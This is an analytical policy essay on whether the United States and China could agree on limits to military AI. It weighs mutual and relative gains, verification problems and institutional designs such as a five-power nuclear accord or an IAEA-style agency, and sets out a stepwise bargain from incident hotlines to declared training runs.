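A rule that protected Russian early-warning radars would deprive Ukraine of a useful target and give it nothing in return. Great powers judge proposals in the same way, so limits on military AI have a better chance if each power can see what it would get from them. Chinese and American advocates of talks argue that rivals could all be safer under rules they write together than in an unrestrained race. Critics expect one side to gain and the other to regret signing.

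### What rivals could gain

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. In office he tried to keep the United States ahead in AI while his government negotiated with China about the technology's dangers. He and others who favour talks describe five kinds of gain: fewer accidents, slower spread of dangerous weapons, more time to decide in a crisis, lower costs, and influence over rules that will bind other countries.

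Each side gains when the other's military systems fail less often, because one side's faulty machine can start a war that both would lose. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of papers from Tsinghua University, warn that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. During the Cold War the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington may again want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, but warns that such help could speed up China's AI development.

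In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison recall that Washington and Moscow each had reason to care how well the other guarded its arsenal, since terrorists who stole a weapon from one could threaten both. They saw a similar common interest between the United States and China. Sullivan's list of possible terrorist uses of AI includes new biological weapons and lethal drones that strike with little or no notice.

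Qi fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". AI shortens the time commanders have to decide, he writes, and each new deployment pushes the other side to spend as much or more to catch up. If both slowed down, neither would have to fall behind, and officers would have longer to check an alarm. It is less certain that slowing down would save money. The naval treaty of 1922 did so because governments cancelled battleships they would otherwise have paid for, whereas private companies pay for much of the development of advanced AI and would continue that work.

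On influence, Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China had a "narrow window of opportunity" to write guidelines while only they could train the most sophisticated models. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua contributors, expects AI to help define the rules of the future international order and wants the two countries to set an example early. China has a particular reason to take part because, as Xiao complains, some governments are already settling rules through alliances that exclude it. Washington could expect China to respect the rules more if China had helped to write them.

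### Why sceptics expect to lose

Rivals care about who gains more. Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. McGuire led policy on China and AI on the National Security Council when Sullivan ran it, so the two disagree despite having dealt with the same Chinese officials' positions.

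A small change to the Stag Hunt described earlier shows how much relative gains matter. In that game a state got 3 if both sides held back, and 2 if it raced alone while its rival got 0. Suppose each state now subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *k* of its rival's. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3*k*, while racing alone is still worth 2. If its rival holds back, a state does better by holding back too only if 3 − 3*k* > 2, or *k* < 1/3. A government that counts each point its rival gains as more than a third of a point lost will race even if it is certain that the rival will hold back. When *k* is between 1/3 and 1, both states still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

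A government that expects to win has even less reason to share. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and said China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times.

If one side cheats on a treaty, the side that obeys it is worse off. Michaela Dodge, of the think tank National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of several chip companies, argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026). They add that detecting a breach is not enough, since other governments knew that Germany was violating the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it.

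Both countries also suspect that the other would use an agreement to gain or keep an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control in order to slow the leader down. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union.

Either suspicion could be justified, depending on the terms. McGuire puts the American lead at eight months. If both countries stopped where they are, China would stay eight months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both accepted a ceiling at the present American level, China would catch up in about eight months. This makes it hard to find a limit on capability that both would sign. A rule on use, such as the one that people must decide on nuclear launches, is easier to agree on because it restricts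 the leader and the follower about equally.

Dodge and Hochberg's case is strongest against limits on capability. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model may write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. This flexibility is also a reason to regulate particular military uses, which they hardly discuss. McGuire, who does discuss them, calls the 2024 promise on nuclear use sensible but "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, it would be a second case, though a weak one, since neither government had planned to let software start a major operation.

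McGuire's remedy is to tighten chip export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months, when a worried China would negotiate seriously. But with that large a lead, the United States would have much less reason to limit itself. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. The Cold War fits that view better than McGuire's. The superpowers agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, when the United States was far ahead, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

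Even if the United States and China each care only about relative position, both benefit from keeping dangerous weapons from third parties, because doing so strengthens them relative to everyone else without giving either an advantage over the other. This helps explain why Bessent made the spread of powerful models the first subject of the 2026 talks. It also gives other countries a reason to be suspicious.

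### Four ways to organise it

Rivals could build several kinds of institution together. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long comparable agreements took.

| Structure | Members | Obligations | Checking | Who can block it | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China core that others join | Two, then any state that accepts the text | Human control of nuclear use, incident reports, perhaps protection for other strategic systems | Each side's own intelligence | Either of the two | A year or more for each modest promise |
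| Five-nuclear-power accord | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France | Human control of nuclear use, reviews of each state's own safeguards | None at first | Any of the five | One or two years for a declaration, if Russia agrees |
| Framework treaty with later protocols | Open to all | General duties first, specific limits in protocols | Whatever each protocol provides | Depends on the voting rule; states can stay out of a protocol | Five to seven years to the first protocol |
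| Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States with advanced AI, then others | Declare activities and admit inspectors | Permanent inspectorate | Any leading state, by staying out; permanent members of the Security Council could veto UN penalties | About four years to create, more than 15 to reach full inspections |

Sun has proposed the first structure in most detail. China and the United States would invite other nuclear powers to join the Lima consensus on human control of nuclear use, take it to the United Nations, and extend it to other strategic systems after experts had worked out in unofficial talks which ones to include. Russia is the weak point. According to Sullivan, Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and China knew that a separate agreement with Washington would expose a difference with its partner. China accepted this in 2024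 for a one-sentence agreement but might not for a longer one.

The five-power accord has more support. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, based on talks among experts from all five countries between 2022 and 2024, would begin with joint declarations and work towards a global agreement. Qi would also use the five-power forum, along with a wider "Permanent Five Plus". The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), an appeal by Nobel laureates and technical experts, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states as a first step.

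The five governments would have to start almost from nothing. They have sponsored a dialogue of experts and young scholars on nuclear risks since 2009, but it leaves out AI, according to a Future of Life Institute (2025) briefing. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" or "human in the loop". NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has a proposal that would not require governments to agree on definitions or admit inspectors. It wants the five to endorse "fail-safe" reviews, in which each state examines its own forces for ways someone could use a weapon without authority or by mistake.

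A framework treaty sets general duties first and leaves specific ones to later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes one for AI and lists its use in weapons among the risks. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a hybrid that is broad in scope but includes firm obligations from the start where states agree. The usual model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Two-thirds of the protocol's members can tighten its existing limits for all of them.

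The CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols, and its consensus rule let Russia block a new protocol in November. A second framework would therefore do better only with a different voting rule, which the great powers would probably resist. They might also insist on excluding armed forces. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, the first binding international AI treaty, excludes national defence.

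Kissinger and Allison wanted the countries with advanced AI to negotiate an international framework and, eventually, an agency like the IAEA. They also recalled how the first attempt at international control of atomic weapons failed. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority control all atomic weapons and the means of making them, with penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, insisting that the United States give up its bombs first.

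The IAEA that opened in 1957 was much more modest. President Eisenhower had proposed it four years earlier in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which also offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg think this help did harm, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most states had no duty to open all their nuclear material to inspection until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

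An AI agency would face both difficulties, and inspectors know much less about checking software than about measuring uranium. The United States would also have to drop its opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which Trump has stated, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agency would offer the best checks of the four structures, but it is the least likely to exist within ten years. The first two could begin with a page of text and later supply the content of a protocol.

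### What could change a sceptical government's mind

China would most like to offer restraint in exchange for access to chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), American technical experts came to the Geneva talks in May 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while Chinese foreign policy experts pressed for an end to export controls. Carnegie favours talks but rejects any exchange of "chips for safety". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls off the agenda altogether.

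If the United States supplied chips in return for a promise about China's software, China could break the promise at any time, perhaps unnoticed, and the United States could not take back the chips. Washington would do better to offer something it can withdraw, such as lower tariffs or permission to rent computing power in data centres abroad, although China would keep any model it had already trained there. In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department instead tightened limits on chips, including those that Chinese customers rent overseas.

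Linking issues also means a quarrel over one can stop progress on the other. Xiao makes a smaller request, that governments avoid new sanctions immediately before a round of talks. Washington would have to delay sanctions by a few weeks.

Reciprocal steps can work without any payment. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later accused Russia of not completing its promised cuts. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments wanted to bring these weapons under tighter control. Such steps suit weapons that both sides already consider a liability, which might come to include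 drones that nobody can recall.

An exit clause makes an agreement easier to join, because a government that fears being trapped knows how it can leave. R Street distinguishes a party that leaves openly, as Japan left the naval treaty system, from one that stays in and cheats, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. An exit clause doesn't help against secret cheating, but a notice period helps with open exit by giving rivals time to respond. Japan had to give two years' notice, but its rivals needed years to build the battleships they had forgone. An army that had agreed not to use an autonomous mode could switch it back on within days if its crews had kept up their training, so six months' notice might be enough.

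Armed forces will also insist on an exception for missile defence, because people are too slow to stop an incoming missile. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires no senior review for certain supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden attack. An agreement could include a similar exception, allowing automatic fire at missiles and drones that approach what the system is defending.

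The United States and the Soviet Union restricted nationwide missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to reduce the pressure to strike first in a crisis. The United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the entire country, and China and Russia condemned it. An exception for defensive systems that covered Golden Dome would leave China worrying about its ability to retaliate, which is one of the fears an agreement is supposed to calm.

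### A bargain in four steps

Suppose that Washington and Beijing try to combine these ideas, taking the cheapest step first.

1. Each names an emergency contact point, and they agree on a short standard message for AI incidents.
2. They put the Shenzhen understanding into one written text that defines a "major" military action.
3. They promise that only a person may order an attack on the other's early-warning radars or missile submarines. Automatic defence against incoming missiles remains legal.
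4. Each declares in advance any very large AI training run, including military ones. In return, the United States lets Chinese companies rent more advanced chips.

The first step requires almost no sacrifice from either side. Qi would confine such a channel to finding out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. Each message would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, and what it has done to contain the problem. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back* likewise suggests starting by exchanging information without expecting an agreement. An unrelated dispute could still interrupt this step, but neither side would have a military reason to abandon it.

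The second step would take months of argument over what counts as "major". American and Chinese planners would both want a narrow definition, which would make an agreement easier to reach but weaker.

In the third step, each side gives up something a commander might use. Warning radars are mostly large and fixed, so crews could program radar-hunting munitions to avoid them. Submarines are harder because the promise would cover attacks but not tracking. The US Navy could keep using AI to track Chinese missile submarines, and China would continue to fear losing them. Beijing might still accept because it would be no worse off, and the Americans would remain free to attack if a person gave the order.

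The bargain would most likely break at the fourth step. The analysis in War on the Rocks examines a similar agreement, to declare training runs above a set amount of computing, and argues that each solution to one verification problem makes another worse. Limiting inspectors' access to protect secrets leaves doubt, which domestic opponents use to demand more access. Better AI makes cheating easier to detect but also lets inspectors infer more from what they see.

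China's declarations would show where its best chips are and how well its own chips perform. American officials could use that information to find smuggled chips and tighten the controls the bargain was meant to loosen. Members of Congress would ask how anyone knew China had declared every run. The administration would then ask for visits to Chinese sites, Beijing would call this spying and refuse, and the refusal would look like proof of cheating. By then Chinese companies would have had months of access to the rented chips.

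If each of the first three steps stood on its own, the contact points and the promise about radars could continue. But if Washington had offered chips for the whole package, Beijing could drop all of it when the chips stopped. This is a good reason to keep the chip trade out of the early steps, even though it leaves the later ones without a reward.

Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues instead that narrow deals between hostile governments will not be enough as AI advances, and that wide economic, scientific and cultural contact would give each country an informal view of what the other is doing. This contact would help at the fourth step, where formal inspection fails, but it would take years to rebuild. The first three steps can be taken before then.

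### Countries outside the core

Sun denies that cooperation between China and the United States would create a "G2" that runs the world. Other governments have some reason to doubt him. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the crisis mechanism Xi proposed in Shenzhen was for the three largest nuclear powers. The leaders' declaration there also defended the immunity of state officials in international courts, three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told The Korea Times.

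Some smaller countries would still gain from a deal they had no part in. If American and Chinese drones started a war near Taiwan, the first places hit would be Taiwan, Japan, which hosts American bases, and perhaps the Philippines. A shared agreement would also spare governments from choosing between two sets of rules. Xiao notes that some in Washington see China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and AI supply chains.

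How a rule affects outsiders depends on whom it restricts. The promise that humans decide on nuclear use binds only the states that have nuclear weapons and protects everyone else. A ban on exporting autonomous drones would keep them from armed groups, but also from a country such as Ukraine that faces a larger neighbour, while the great powers kept their own. Poorer governments would have good grounds to refuse it unless the exporters accepted limits as well.

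Countries that a five-power accord would exclude have already shown that they want a say. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, so all 118 votes in favour came from such countries. The accord would also exclude India, which has nuclear weapons and a large software industry. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it might reject a five-power text on AI too unless it helped to write it.

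A core agreement between the United States and China could also benefit their neighbours with little extra effort. The two governments could publish the text and let any state join on the same terms. They could also share incident reports with the countries nearest the incident. If drones collided off the coast of Japan or the Philippines, for example, that country would receive the same report as the United States and China.
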